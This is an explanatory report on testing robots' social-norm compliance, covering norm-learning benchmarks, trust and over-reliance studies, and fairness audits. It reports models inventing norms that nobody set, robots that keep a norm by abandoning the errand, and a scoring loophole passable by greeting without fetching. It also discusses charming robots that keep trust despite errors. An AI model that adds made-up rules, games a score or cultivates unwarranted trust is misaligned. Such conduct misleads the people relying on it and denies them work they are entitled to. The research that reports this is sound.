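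But the experiment probably exaggerates the difference. Whoever wrote the descriptions knew which norm applied, and their choice of facts is a strong hint. The description for the private bedroom tells the planner to consider whether to enter even though the door is open, which comes close to stating the norm. Nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms suited the scene, so the fault may also lie in the search.

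Retrieval worked better in EgoNormia, which gave the model similar situations with their answers instead of general norms. This raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8 to 49.2 per cent, while randomly chosen situations raised it only to 41.3. A worked example may help more than a general rule because it also shows which details mattered.

The generated notes are more realistic than the human descriptions, since no one will be there to describe each room to the robot. A small model trained on 1,100 synthetic images wrote the notes, and it identified the right norm in 67.3 per cent of scenes. When the researchers hid the picture from this model and gave it only the goal, the planner's rate of doing both things right fell from 46.0 to 15.8 per cent, so the notes depended on what was in the room and weren't just guesses based on the goal.

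Planners can also choose an action they see over the appropriate one. *EgoGapBench* (2026) took 543 questions from EgoNormia and added an action visible in the video as an extra answer option. Models often chose it and their accuracy fell, whereas adding a random action had no such effect. A robot with this weakness might see a customer push into the queue at the post office and do the same.

### Learning a norm that nobody states

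A robot can't have learned a ward's private customs from the internet. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can pick up such customs, using 50 invented norms. One requires the queue to bend left from the counter, another lets people move only on even-numbered turns, and a third assigns exits by shirt colour. Because the norms are arbitrary, a model can't succeed by remembering how people usually behave.

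The model plays a newcomer in a simple simulated café, seen from above as a grid, with six to ten characters in it at a time. It has errands to run, such as ordering and then leaving. Anyone who breaks the hidden norm gets a red X that everybody can see for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to watch, act and write down what it thinks the norm is. It then uses its final hypothesis in new test runs, without being able to revise it. These runs are designed so that the shortest route always breaks the norm, and a run counts as a joint success only if the newcomer finishes its errands without any violations.

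Claude Opus 5 did best, with 55.3 per cent joint success in the café and 51.3 per cent in places it hadn't seen before, such as a library or a bank. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.0 per cent in the café and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0 per cent. The small open models scored between 0 and 3.3 per cent. The errands themselves were easy for Opus 5, which completed 95.7 per cent of its goals.

The researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the norm at the start, and its joint success rose to 90.7 per cent. A planning program with the norm built in scored 100 per cent, so a perfect score was possible. GPT-5.6 Sol's shortfall therefore divides as follows:

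- lost in learning the norm: 90.7 − 44.0 = 46.7 percentage points
- lost in applying it: 100 − 90.7 = 9.3 percentage points

Learning the norms was about five times as hard as applying them. The ratio would probably differ in a real building, because moving one square on a grid is much easier than finding the end of a queue in a photograph. NormAct's planners broke more than a third of norms even when they were given the rule.

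A total score can also mislead someone choosing between models. Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 66.7 to 20.8 per cent on queueing norms, but lost by 30.3 to 48.5 per cent on norms about sharing out seats, doors and space.

People reached 88 per cent, but the researchers counted only the best performance on each norm, so this isn't an average person's score. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, which gives about four attempts per norm. If each attempt either succeeded or failed, a 41 per cent chance of success on each would give a best-of-four score of 88 per cent, since 1 − 0.59⁴ ≈ 0.88. The result shows that people could solve the tasks, which is what Li and colleagues wanted to check, but not that people are better at them than Opus 5.

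### What the models learned from

The models improved their hypotheses most after breaking the norm themselves, less after another character got a red X, and hardly at all after characters behaved correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol hypothesised that nobody was allowed to move within six squares of someone from another group. It then observed other characters make 173 such moves without a penalty, but changed the hypothesis only when it received a red X itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

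This weakness matters outside the simulation because a robot that learns from its own violations has to offend or obstruct people first. It also has to notice their reactions, which can be less obvious than a red X. A nurse may only sigh, or say nothing and avoid the robot afterwards.

Models also made up norms. Li and colleagues broke the models' final hypotheses into separate rules and found that 43 per cent of the rules in Opus 5's hypotheses had no basis in the real norm. In one case, Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bent left, then added a required exit route and areas to keep out of. A robot that did this on a ward might take long detours around an ordinary patch of floor, and staff would not know why.

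GPT-5.6 Sol was fairly good at telling a norm from a habit. In tests of eight norms it had mastered, the researchers gave all the other characters an irrelevant habit, such as leaving by the same door. The model still scored 100 per cent on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm.

Training has helped only a little so far. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best training combined choosing permitted moves with judging whether other characters' moves broke the norm, and it raised joint success from 0 to 13.7 per cent. Accuracy on the training exercises, tested with unfamiliar norms, rose much more, from 39.7 to 70.2 per cent. The model still learned almost nothing from watching others. A larger model might gain more from training.

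### Who decides what the right answer is

NormGym's designers know the right answers because they invented its norms, but tests based on real life depend on somebody's judgement. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked people to review EgoNormia's answers, and the reviewers often disagreed with them. In a video of someone mowing a lawn, EgoNormia's answer is to rake up the clippings. The reviewers thought that the person should finish mowing the strip first and that the answer neglected safety.

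NoRA therefore has no multiple-choice options. The model proposes its own actions and backs them with reasons and visible facts, and the researchers compare these with a list of reasonable actions, about three per clip. The overall score is the cube root of the product of three scores, for the actions (A), the facts (F) and how well the reasons support the actions (S):

R = (A × F × S)^(1/3)

A model with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would get 0.43 rather than the simple average of 0.63. A model therefore can't make up for bad reasons with a sensible action. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 12 models, at 0.385.

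When three people each chose one action for each of the same 30 clips, any two of them picked the same listed action in only 50 to 63 per cent of cases. The models' answers were usually closer to the reference answers than the people's were. The NoRA researchers warn against treating this as a contest between people and models, but the results suggest that a low score can mean that someone chose a different reasonable action.

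Abrams and colleagues also found that people disagreed about how to interpret ambiguous requests. They started with 120 scenes and kept only the 51 in which the object they expected was people's most popular choice, or tied for it. Even in those scenes, people chose that object alone in only 31 to 65 per cent of answers, depending on the norm, so a model marked wrong may have given the same answer as many people.

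Scoring rules can be too lenient as well. In one NormAct task, the robot's goal is to get a toy, and a person is in the way. Speaking to the person counts as reaching the goal, and leaving the toy alone counts as following the norm. A robot could pass on both scores by saying hello and never fetching the toy.

### From simulated scenes to real robots

NormAct and NormGym leave out much of what makes a real building difficult for a robot. NormAct's tasks are short, and its planners choose from ready-made actions such as "knock on a door" without controlling an arm. NormGym's norms never change, its characters follow scripts, and its sanctions are immediate and public. Neither test covers disagreement about norms, such as between the day and night staff on a ward.

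Companies have since released stronger models, so the percentages may understate what a new planner can do. Designers should rerun such tests on the model they plan to use.

There is less evidence from physical robots. Rezaei and colleagues wrote 11 questions about footage filmed from a robot's point of view. GPT-4o got one fully right, or five when given similar situations retrieved from EgoNormia, and people got eight. Eleven questions are too few to measure anything precisely, and the model was only answering them, not controlling the robot. SONAR did run on a real Nao robot, which saluted people because a captain's hat was lying on a table. A simulation that labels every object correctly would never reveal that mistake.

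### A test for one site

A designer can adapt the best parts of these tests to a single building. For example, a hospital might want to know whether its delivery robot will avoid interrupting a nurse who is counting out tablets.

1. Choose about ten norms from the catalogue, starting with those that would do most harm if the robot broke them. Include prohibitions, which surveys tend to miss. Whether each norm is fair needs a separate check.
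2. For each norm, write an errand in which the quickest way to finish breaks it. The robot might have to get a signature from the nurse who is counting, while a colleague who could also sign stands further away. Have a person steer the robot through the errand to confirm that it can reach the goal and keep the norm.
3. Make a second version with one detail changed so that the norm no longer applies. Here the nearest nurse has finished counting and is free to talk. If the robot avoids her in both versions, it has learned to avoid nurses rather than to avoid interrupting them.
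4. Before anyone sees the robot's answers, ask staff and patients separately and anonymously which actions would be acceptable. Accept every action that most of them accept. If they are split, don't use the scene to mark the robot right or wrong, but do tell whoever maintains the catalogue.
5. Run each scene without a hint, then with a description of the relevant facts, then with the rule stated. Separately, ask the planner what one should do when a nurse is counting tablets. Comparing the results helps to locate the fault, as the table below shows.
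6. Score the goal and the norm separately, from what the robot does. Repeat each scene at least 30 times, with small changes in where people stand. A robot that breaks a norm one time in ten has about a one in three chance of getting through ten runs without a violation, but only a 4 per cent chance of getting through 30.
7. If the robot is supposed to learn local norms, invent a harmless one, such as leaving trolleys to the left of a certain door. Let the robot watch staff follow it and correct one another. Check whether it complies before anyone has to correct it, and whether it has picked up any rules that nobody intended.
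8. Start in simulation, then use the real robot with staff playing the nurses and patients, then try a quiet shift with someone ready to stop it. Set a pass mark for each norm in advance, because a good average can conceal a norm that the robot never keeps.

| Result | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer when asked about the norm | It doesn't know the norm | Add the norm to the planner's instructions |
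| Right answer, but complies only with the facts or the rule | It doesn't notice what matters in the scene | Improve the cameras or software that describe the scene |
| Right answer, but complies only with the rule | It doesn't connect the facts with the norm | State the rule whenever those facts are present |
| Breaks the norm even with the rule | It can't carry the norm out, or puts the errand first | Block the action with a written rule, or give the errand to a person |
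| Keeps the norm but abandons the errand | It is too cautious | Tell it about acceptable alternatives, such as asking the other nurse |

The hospital should rerun the scenes whenever the supplier updates the planner, the catalogue changes or the ward moves its medicine trolley. It should also keep a few scenes hidden from the supplier, so that nobody can tune the robot to pass them.

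## Measuring the effect on people's trust

A robot can pass every test of its manners and still be bad for the people around it, for example if they start relying on it for things it does poorly. Its makers therefore need to measure how people respond to it and specify which response they are measuring.

A hospital robot might greet a patient by name, wait for a pause in her conversation and tell her that her tablets are due at four o'clock. She likes the robot if she enjoys having it around, trusts it about her tablets if she expects it to be right about them, and relies on it if she takes them at four because it told her to. Whether the robot deserves her trust depends on how often it gets the time right, not on how she feels about it.

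People often rely on machines they don't particularly trust, and don't rely on ones they do trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people may rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time or reducing their workload. It defines over-reliance as a behavior, such as accepting a wrong answer or delegating a task they should have kept.

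A robot's good manners can make people like, trust and rely on it more without making it more reliable. A patient who enjoys a robot's greeting may assume the robot is careful and take the tablets it gives her. But the software that greets her may be unconnected to the software that reads her prescription, and the prescription may be out of date.

### Playing against a robot that cheats

There is better evidence that bad manners reduce trust than that good manners inflate it. *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (Lawrence, 2023), a University of Waterloo thesis, describes an experiment in which people played a scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. The player and the robot each took five turns finding household objects in a cluttered laboratory. The researchers told players they would earn two dollars for each object they found, though everyone received the same payment.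 They also asked players to keep the noise down because colleagues nearby were doing sensitive audio work.

The researchers recruited 62 people aged 18 to 41 and analysed data from 60 of them. For a random half, the robot behaved well on its first turn and then broke a different norm on each of the other four:

- It rammed two boxes marked "Fragile" to reach an object behind them.
- It ran out of time and kept searching through half of the player's turn.
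- It made a loud, unpleasant noise when it found an object.
- It took a cup from the player's tray with the words "Don't mind if I do, haha", which cost the player two dollars.

For the other half, Fetch kept to its time and gave up when it couldn't reach or find an object. Two hidden operators ran the game and parts of the robot's behaviour, but players believed that it was acting on its own. Afterwards they filled in questionnaires, with these average results:

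| Scale and possible range | Well-behaved robot | Norm-breaking robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to rely on the robot in future (5–25) | 14.65 | 12.57 | 0.046 |
| Enjoyment (9–45) | 37.58 | 35.03 | 0.042 |
| Discomfort (6–30) | 11.55 | 14.80 | 0.0025 |
| Perceived competence (5–25) | 18.94 | 17.87 | 0.183 |
| Perceived warmth (5–25) | 13.23 | 13.30 | 0.933 |

Trust (the first scale) and enjoyment each fell by about half a standard deviation, a moderate amount, and discomfort rose by about 0.8 standard deviations. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the robot's behaviour had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The results for trust and enjoyment are only just significant. The researchers compared six scales, including one for general user experience that showed no significant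 difference. A strict correction for six comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.05 / 6 ≈ 0.008, and only the result for discomfort would still be significant.

*Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants’ Trust* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2025), the later journal article, also says in its abstract that the robot's perceived competence was "compromised". In the thesis, that difference was not significant. The thesis result is understandable, since the rude robot announced what it was doing and got the objects it was after.

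The bigger problem is that the group playing the well-behaved robot usually won, while the group playing the cheating robot often lost by a single object. Losing may therefore have caused some of the lost enjoyment, and perhaps some of the lost trust. The robot was also an opponent, so nobody had a chance to rely on it, and the trust scale measured only what people said they would do in future.

### What the sensors showed

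The Waterloo researchers also put sensors on each player's hand to measure sweating and heart rate. Before the game, players read a story for four minutes and then played *Fruit Ninja*, a fast tablet game, for another four, to provide readings for when they were calm and when they were excited. A faulty sensor and other technical problems left usable data from only 25 people, 13 of whom had met the norm-breaking robot.

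Those 13 had significantly more bursts of sweating during each of the four violations than while reading. Except when the boxes were rammed, their rate during the violations did not differ significantly from their rate during *Fruit Ninja*. Players in the other group stayed close to their reading level throughout. The heart data showed a similar pattern, but the differences between the violations and reading were not significant.

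Lawrence and colleagues describe this as elevated stress. Sweating is a sign of arousal, but it doesn't show whether someone is upset. The researchers who coded the videos saw more anger and surprise in the group with the rude robot, but also more amusement. One player said "I felt very annoyed" about the stolen cup, and another thought the way the robot knocked over the box was funny. A hospital that fitted its visitors with sweat sensors would have trouble telling whether a robot was frightening or entertaining them.

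### Sixty-nine other studies

*The Role of Social Norms in Human–Robot Interaction* (Lawrence, Jouaiti and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, reviews the wider research. An earlier version, which forms a chapter of the thesis, covers 69 studies published between 2006 and early 2023, selected from 3,227 search results. In general, people found robots that followed social norms more acceptable, trustworthy and effective than robots that didn't.

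There were exceptions. People waiting for a lift found a robot less intrusive when it stood in a fixed place outside the queue, like a machine, than when it queued like a person. In one experiment, people's ratings of a robot's reliability and trustworthiness had no effect on whether they obeyed it, even when it asked them to throw letters in the bin or water a plant with orange juice. If the hospital had only asked those people whether they trusted the robot, it would have learned little about what they were willing to do at the robot's request.

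The evidence is broad but not very deep. The review lists 18 studies of how robots move around people and 18 of how they communicate, but only two of cheating. Most of the studies measured a single short meeting. In some, people saw only a photograph, video or simulation of a robot, and Lawrence criticises the field for depending on these and on questionnaires. The chapter doesn't grade the studies or combine their results into an average effect, so it supports the claim that norms usually help but doesn't show by how much.

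Even in live experiments, a hidden person often controls the robot, as at Waterloo. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) points out that researchers have rarely examined how trust forms with fully autonomous robots. A human operator can avoid the awkward delays and misheard words that people will encounter with an autonomous robot, so these experiments may overestimate how much people would trust a well-mannered one.

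### When a charming robot makes mistakes

*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people react when the humanoid robot Pepper breaks the norms of cooperative conversation. The experiment measured people's decisions, brain activity and hormones along with their opinions. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory. Half met a Pepper that gestured, nodded and made eye contact. The others met a motionless Pepper that said the same things. A hidden operator followed a script in both cases.

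Each man had three rounds with the robot. A round began with small talk on a topic such as travel or music. He then imagined being stranded on a desert island and picked the most useful of three items, and the robot argued for one he hadn't chosen. Next he ranked five paintings and listened to the robot's criticism, after which he could change his ranking. The researchers counted how often he changed a decision to match the robot's advice.

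The robot made sense in the first two rounds. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons, interrupted, and asked the man to repeat himself. Self-reported trust fell sharply with both versions of the robot, and its influence on decisions fell by more than half.

It is less clear how much the gestures mattered. According to the paper's abstract, expressive design can make errors "disproportionately damaging to trust". *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' own article for the public, reports that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. But when the expressive robot made errors, men who met it had more activity in brain areas involved in thinking about other minds, as if a person had been rude to them. Among these men, those with more of the hormone oxytocin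 in their saliva also trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. The researchers found that link in exploratory analyses, so other teams need to replicate it.

Oxytocin is known as the "love hormone", so the team was surprised when it rose as the robot misbehaved. They suggest it made people more alert to a bad partner. The University of Zurich reported in August 2026 that oxytocin increases trust in men who are otherwise not very trusting. The hormone evidently does different things in different situations, so designers can't use it as a simple measure of trust.

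The experiment has other limits. All the participants were men. In the main experiment the errors always came in the last round, when people may have been tired or bored, although a check that varied the order found small effects in the same direction. The errors also mixed bad manners with bad reasoning. If the men stopped listening because the robot's arguments no longer made sense, they were right to do so, and their trust was better calibrated than if they had kept listening.

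### Following a robot too far

Other people have kept following robots after seeing them fail. In the best-known example, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech first had a robot guide each participant in an ordinary navigation task. They then set off a fire alarm and filled the building with artificial smoke, and the participant had to decide whether to follow the robot out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

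Twenty-six people are enough to show that the result wasn't a fluke. If only 89 per cent of people would follow such a robot, a group of 26 would all follow it about one time in 20. But some participants may have assumed that a university wouldn't let its robot lead them into danger, so the result may not apply in a real fire.

Later work suggests that people's willingness to follow a robot depends on what else they can see and hear. In *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), people in a simulated emergency could follow a robot or a crowd running to a different exit, and most followed the crowd. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people were more likely to go against the crowd if the robot explained itself. One of the researchers, Alan Wagner, also worked on the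 2016 experiment. In the abstract of his talk *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), he still says that people tend to trust robots too much in emergencies.

People may defer to robots in quieter settings too. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 people online a video of a healthcare robot in a family home. The robot says it is four o'clock and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers the medication being due at five. Asked to put themselves in the user's place, 113 people chose four o'clock and 53 chose five, so 68 per cent of those who chose either time sided with the robot.

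Wang and colleagues call this a tendency towards overtrust. That term is slightly too strong, because the video doesn't establish who was right, and a schedule stored in a machine is often more reliable than someone's memory. The participants' explanations are more worrying. Of the 35 people who thought that the robot had probably malfunctioned or had the wrong information, 16 would still have taken the medication at the time it gave, and 12 of the 35 who thought that somebody else had changed its settings would have done the same.

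### Can good manners mislead?

None of this yet shows that manners are to blame. The evacuation robot didn't win people over with courtesy. The argument that norm compliance can be misleading evidence of competence goes like this:

1. Among people, good manners and competence often go together, because training and experience tend to improve both.
2. People have learned to treat the first as a sign of the second, and they do the same with robots.
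3. A robot's makers can give it good manners without making it any better at its job.
4. People will therefore expect too much of a polite robot, and rely on it when they shouldn't.

Some invented numbers show how the mistake works. Suppose 80 per cent of competent receptionists are attentive to visitors, but only 40 per cent of incompetent ones. A visitor who starts out thinking that a receptionist is as likely to be competent as not should change her mind when he turns out to be attentive:

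0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67

She is now right to put his chance of being competent at 67 per cent. But if a manufacturer installs the same attentive behaviour in all its robots, competent or not, seeing that behaviour leaves a robot's chance of being competent at 50 per cent. A visitor who judges the robot as she would a person will overestimate that chance by 17 percentage points.

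An important exception to this argument is that some manners depend on the same abilities as the job. A delivery robot that reliably stops to let people pass must be able to detect them, so its courtesy is fair evidence that it won't run into them, though poor evidence that it has brought the right medicine.

The third step is easy to accept. The norms that Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad gave SONAR, for example, made people more willing to follow its advice without making that advice more accurate. The second and fourth steps need evidence that people trust a bad robot more when it follows social norms.

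In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) asked 80 students to take turns with a robotic dog searching an outdoor area for cubes that would help them crack a code. The dog was good at finding useful cubes for half of the students and bad at it for the other half. Within each half, it was attentive to some students and aloof with others. The attentive dog followed the student around, did a "happy dance" when they found a useful cube and lowered its head when they didn't. The aloof dog kept its distance and didn't react.

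The students then solved nine visual puzzles. Before they answered each one, the dog walked to the answer it recommended. It was wrong on five of the harder puzzles, and the researchers counted how often students chose the same wrong answer. Students who had searched with the incompetent but attentive dog copied its mistakes about as often as students who had searched with a competent one. Those who had searched with the incompetent, aloof dog copied fewer mistakes. The same pattern was stronger in the trust questionnaire.

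In interviews, 68 per cent of the students with the incompetent, attentive dog described high trust in its abilities, compared with 30 per cent of those with the incompetent, aloof one. One student reasoned almost exactly as predicted in the second step, saying of the dog's attentiveness that "it shows how sophisticated it is; you can definitely rely on it". Others sympathised with the dog because they made mistakes themselves. Sympathy can also lead to over-reliance, and better information about the robot's error rate might not prevent that.

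The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of the argument. A hidden operator controlled the dog, and the key difference in copied answers was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). Attentiveness is also broader than following norms, and the dog gave everyone the same polite greeting, so the experiment didn't vary that norm. But the researchers' warning that the dog was still in training and might be wrong evidently didn't protect the students.

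Manor and colleagues see this effect as useful. They suggest a robotic arm in a warehouse could lean, gaze and gesture cheerfully to keep a worker's trust despite occasional errors. That may be reasonable if the errors are harmless and the arm is still learning. But if the arm sometimes drops boxes, the worker is safer being wary of it.

Other studies give the argument less support. In Wang and colleagues' video experiment, about half of the viewers saw a sociable robot that greeted the user, showed empathy and recalled past conversations. The rest saw a plainer robot. Among viewers who chose one of the two times, 74 per cent of those who saw the sociable robot sided with it, compared with 62 per cent of those who saw the plainer one. The 12-point difference fits the argument, but it wasn't statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out either a real effect of that size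 or no effect.

People may like a robot that makes mistakes less if it is polite. *Understandable Robots* (2022) compared polite and impolite robots that did or didn't make mistakes, and the polite robot that made mistakes was the one 68 per cent of participants liked least. The percentages suggest that the study had only 19 participants, and they were stating preferences rather than deciding whether to rely on the robot. *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (2021) concludes from earlier research that performance matters most, and that social norms and relationships don't seem able to override it. The Pepper experiment fits that view, because the robot lost influence once it stopped making sense, even after two pleasant rounds of conversation.

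The difference may come from what people could see. Pepper's mistakes were obvious, and it stopped being polite at the same time. The robotic dog stayed friendly while it failed, and nobody told the students which puzzles they had got wrong. If that explanation is right, manners are most misleading when a robot politely gives bad advice that people can't easily check, such as advice to a patient about her tablets.

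### A plan for measuring trust

A hospital that wants to know whether its robot misleads people should start with a questionnaire that researchers have already validated. Wang and colleagues used the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which Malle developed with Daniel Ullman. People rate how reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent a robot seems on separate scales from 0 to 7, and can also answer that a word doesn't fit. Separate scores help show whether politer behaviour is misleading people. It is fairly harmless if politeness makes the robot seem more benevolent, but it doesn't justify a higher score for competence. The questions should concern a particular job, such as giving directions, because people can reasonably trust a robot with one job and not another.

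Questionnaires tell designers something about reliance. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of AI assistants rather than robots, people accepted more wrong advice when they reported high trust, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.78. When they reported low trust, they rejected more good advice. But the researchers calculated these correlations after grouping interactions by trust level, which hides much of the variation between individuals. In Wang and colleagues' study, viewers who followed the robot rated its performance 4.68 on average, and those who followed the user's memory rated it 4.25. The difference wasn't significant, so a viewer's rating would have been a poor guide to whether they would choose the robot's time or the user's.

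The hospital therefore needs to observe reliance by recording each piece of advice, whether it was right and whether the person took it. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) describes an experiment that would be convenient to run with staff. The participant counts medicines while robots offer to deliver them, and decides each time whether to let the robot go alone or steer it remotely. Steering takes attention away from the counting, but the robot succeeds on only 75 per cent of the deliveries it makes alone. A hospital could run a similar rehearsal, with deliberate errors and no real patients at risk.

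Some participants should use a robot with plainer manners that gives the same advice with the same errors. Otherwise, the hospital could learn that people rely on the robot too much, but not whether its manners are the reason. The polite robot should stay polite when it gives wrong advice, since its manners seem most likely to mislead people then.

One session isn't enough to measure trust. Universität Potsdam's *Beginn einer wundervollen Freundschaft?* (2026) describes a theoretical paper in which researchers argue that people's trust and acceptance develop over repeated encounters, as experience changes what they expect. A nurse who works with the robot every day may discover that it is unreliable about tablets, or may get so used to it that she stops checking. The hospital should measure trust again after a few weeks, after any serious mistake and after each software update.

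Finally, it should report results separately for each group of people and each place the robot works. The Pepper experiment included only men, the Waterloo players had an average age of 24, and the people who searched with the robotic dog were all students. These results may not hold for an 80-year-old patient in pain, or a visitor who reads the robot's face because she can't follow its English.

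### How an average can hide the problem

In this invented example, the hospital's robot mostly gives visitors directions when it is in the lobby, and its advice there is right 90 per cent of the time. On a ward, it mostly answers questions about meals and tablets, and it is right only 50 per cent of the time. It is equally polite in both places. In both, people accept its advice 85 per cent of the time and give it an average trust score of 5.8 out of 7.

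The average looks like a success. To check calibration, the hospital subtracts how often the robot is right from how often people accept its advice:

- lobby: 85 − 90 = −5 percentage points
- ward: 85 − 50 = 35 percentage points

Visitors in the lobby rely on the robot slightly less than its accuracy warrants, while people on the ward over-rely on it by 35 points. A combined figure for observed reliance would hide much of this difference. If the robot gives the same amount of advice in each place, it is right 70 per cent of the time overall, and over-reliance appears to be only 15 points.

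The 35 points also have a concrete meaning. Out of 1,000 pieces of advice on the ward, people accept 850 and only 500 are right, so they must accept at least 350 that are wrong, however good their judgement. If they can't tell good advice from bad, the results are worse:

| Out of 1,000 pieces of advice | Lobby | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 765 | 425 |
| Wrong and accepted | 85 | 425 |
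| Right and rejected | 135 | 75 |
| Wrong and rejected | 15 | 75 |

People on the ward then act on five times as many mistakes as people in the lobby. People could also make many errors even if the gap were zero. If people on the ward accepted half of the advice at random, the gap would disappear, but they would still act on 250 mistakes and ignore 250 good suggestions. The hospital should therefore keep all four counts as well as the gap.

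The hospital could reduce the gap by making the robot less charming on the ward, but that would probably make people less willing to follow its good advice as well as its bad. It would do better to keep the robot just as polite and have it pass questions about pills to a nurse until its answers improve.

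## Checking whether people are treated fairly

A receptionist robot that enforces its dress rule on everyone who breaks it would get full marks for norm compliance. It could still embarrass one small group of visitors day after day. To detect that, an auditor has to compare how the robot treats different groups, and there are at least three things to compare:

- Equal rates of treatment: the robot does a given thing to the same share of each group. If it greets 90 per cent of men, it greets about 90 per cent of women.
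- Equal error rates: the robot makes mistakes equally often with each group. Correcting someone for no reason and overlooking someone who needed help are different mistakes, so the auditor should count them separately.
- Equal burden: the robot's norms and mistakes cost each group about the same in time, effort, embarrassment or lost service.

An auditor can measure rates by counting. Measuring errors also requires deciding what the robot should have done each time, and measuring burden requires asking people how the encounter burdened them.

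### Auditing the receptionist

Take the receptionist robot that Coggins and Steinert imagined, which asks visitors to uncover their faces. In this invented audit, an office reviews 1,000 visits:

| Visitors | Number | Reminded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without religious dress | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| With religious dress | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 85 | 8.5% |

The robot reminded slightly more people without religious dress than with it, so a manager who only counted reminders would see nothing wrong. The rates differ by 35 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for such a gap is

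1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 900 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 points, so the true gap is probably between 25 and 45 points. Chance is a very unlikely explanation. The formula does assume 1,000 separate visitors. If the 40 reminders all went to three women who visit every week, the office has learned less about visitors in general, though it has certainly annoyed three women.

Audits need to run longer when a group is small. If only ten visitors wore religious dress and the robot reminded four of them, the margin of error would be about 30 percentage points, so the gap in reminder rates could be anywhere from 5 to 65 points.

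Whether the robot made any errors depends on the rule. If the office requires every face to be uncovered, and the robot reminded exactly the 85 people whose faces were covered, its error rate was zero for both groups. But suppose the rule exempts religious dress, which covered the faces of 40 of those people, while the other 45 were wearing sunglasses or scarves that they should have taken off. Then, with the same visitors and the same reminders, the robot wrongly corrected 40 of the 100 people in religious dress and none of the 855 other people who had followed the rule.

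### One rule for everyone

The version without an exemption is more troubling because it treats people unfairly even when the robot works perfectly and applies the same rule to everyone. Someone in sunglasses can comply in a second, but a woman in a niqab has to choose between her religious practice and her appointment, or explain herself in a lobby full of strangers.

The office could estimate this roughly. If each of the 45 people loses 5 seconds, and each of the 40 waits three minutes for a member of staff to let her in, the average delay is 0.25 seconds per visitor in the first group and 72 seconds in the second. Those figures leave out humiliation, which the auditor would have to ask visitors about, and anyone who turned back at the door, whom the auditor would have to find.

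British and EU law treat this kind of rule as indirect discrimination and forbid it unless the organisation can justify it. An office that must check visitors against photographs may have a justification, but a woman on the staff could make the check in a side room, without a robot announcing it. An office that finds covered faces impolite should drop the rule, and doing so would bring both rates to zero.

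It could also equalise the rates at 40 per cent (360 out of 900) by having the robot pester another 315 people without religious dress, but nobody would be better off. A gap is a reason to examine the rule, but closing the gap shouldn't become a goal in itself. Some gaps are desirable. For example, a robot that offers to carry bags should offer more often to people on crutches.

Hiding people's religion from the robot would make no difference here, because the rule mentions only faces. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about robots that learn. Most learning programs never receive age, race or gender as an input, but other features of the data can carry the same information. A program that learns from recordings of people walking might infer their gender from their paths, even if a person looking at those paths couldn't.

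### Learning whom to avoid

Engineers often teach robots to move politely by having them imitate recordings of pedestrians. *From Learning to Relearning* (Hurtado, Londoño and Valada, 2021) argues that a robot trained this way can also copy discrimination and segregation. If people in the recordings keep farther away from members of a minority, the program may learn to penalize paths that pass close to such people, and the robot then takes wider detours around them. A cleaning robot that did this would be insulting, and a guide robot might fail to help the people it avoided.

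Routes can also reflect segregation on a larger scale. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which path planning for delivery robots reproduced the age and racial segregation of the cities they served. If a company's customers live mostly in one kind of neighbourhood, a planner that minimises distance will keep the robots there.

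Designers sometimes write the bias in themselves. Hurtado and colleagues examine an earlier navigation model that calculates how much personal space to leave each person. It uses the person's distance, their relationship to the robot, and their gender, which it codes as 0 for a man and 1 for a woman. Under its rules, the robot may enter a man's near zone but never a woman's. The model learns from people's reactions, but it adjusts only the part about relationships, so feedback could never let the robot approach a woman as closely as a man. In a crowd, a guide robot with this model might lose the women it was guiding.

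Hurtado and colleagues argue that even if many women prefer strangers to keep their distance, that preference needn't carry over to robots. If it did on average, the robot could still start at the same distance from everyone and move back when someone steps away.

They accept differences in treatment when there is a good reason for them. A robot may reasonably move at a different speed around older adults, who tend to walk more slowly than young people, but not around people of a different race. This test leaves a lot to judgement, but it rules out the gender variable.

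To catch the less obvious cases, they propose that a robot keep learning after it goes into service, which they call relearning:

1. The robot logs each encounter, including its distance and speed, any collision, and how confident it was that it had detected a person.
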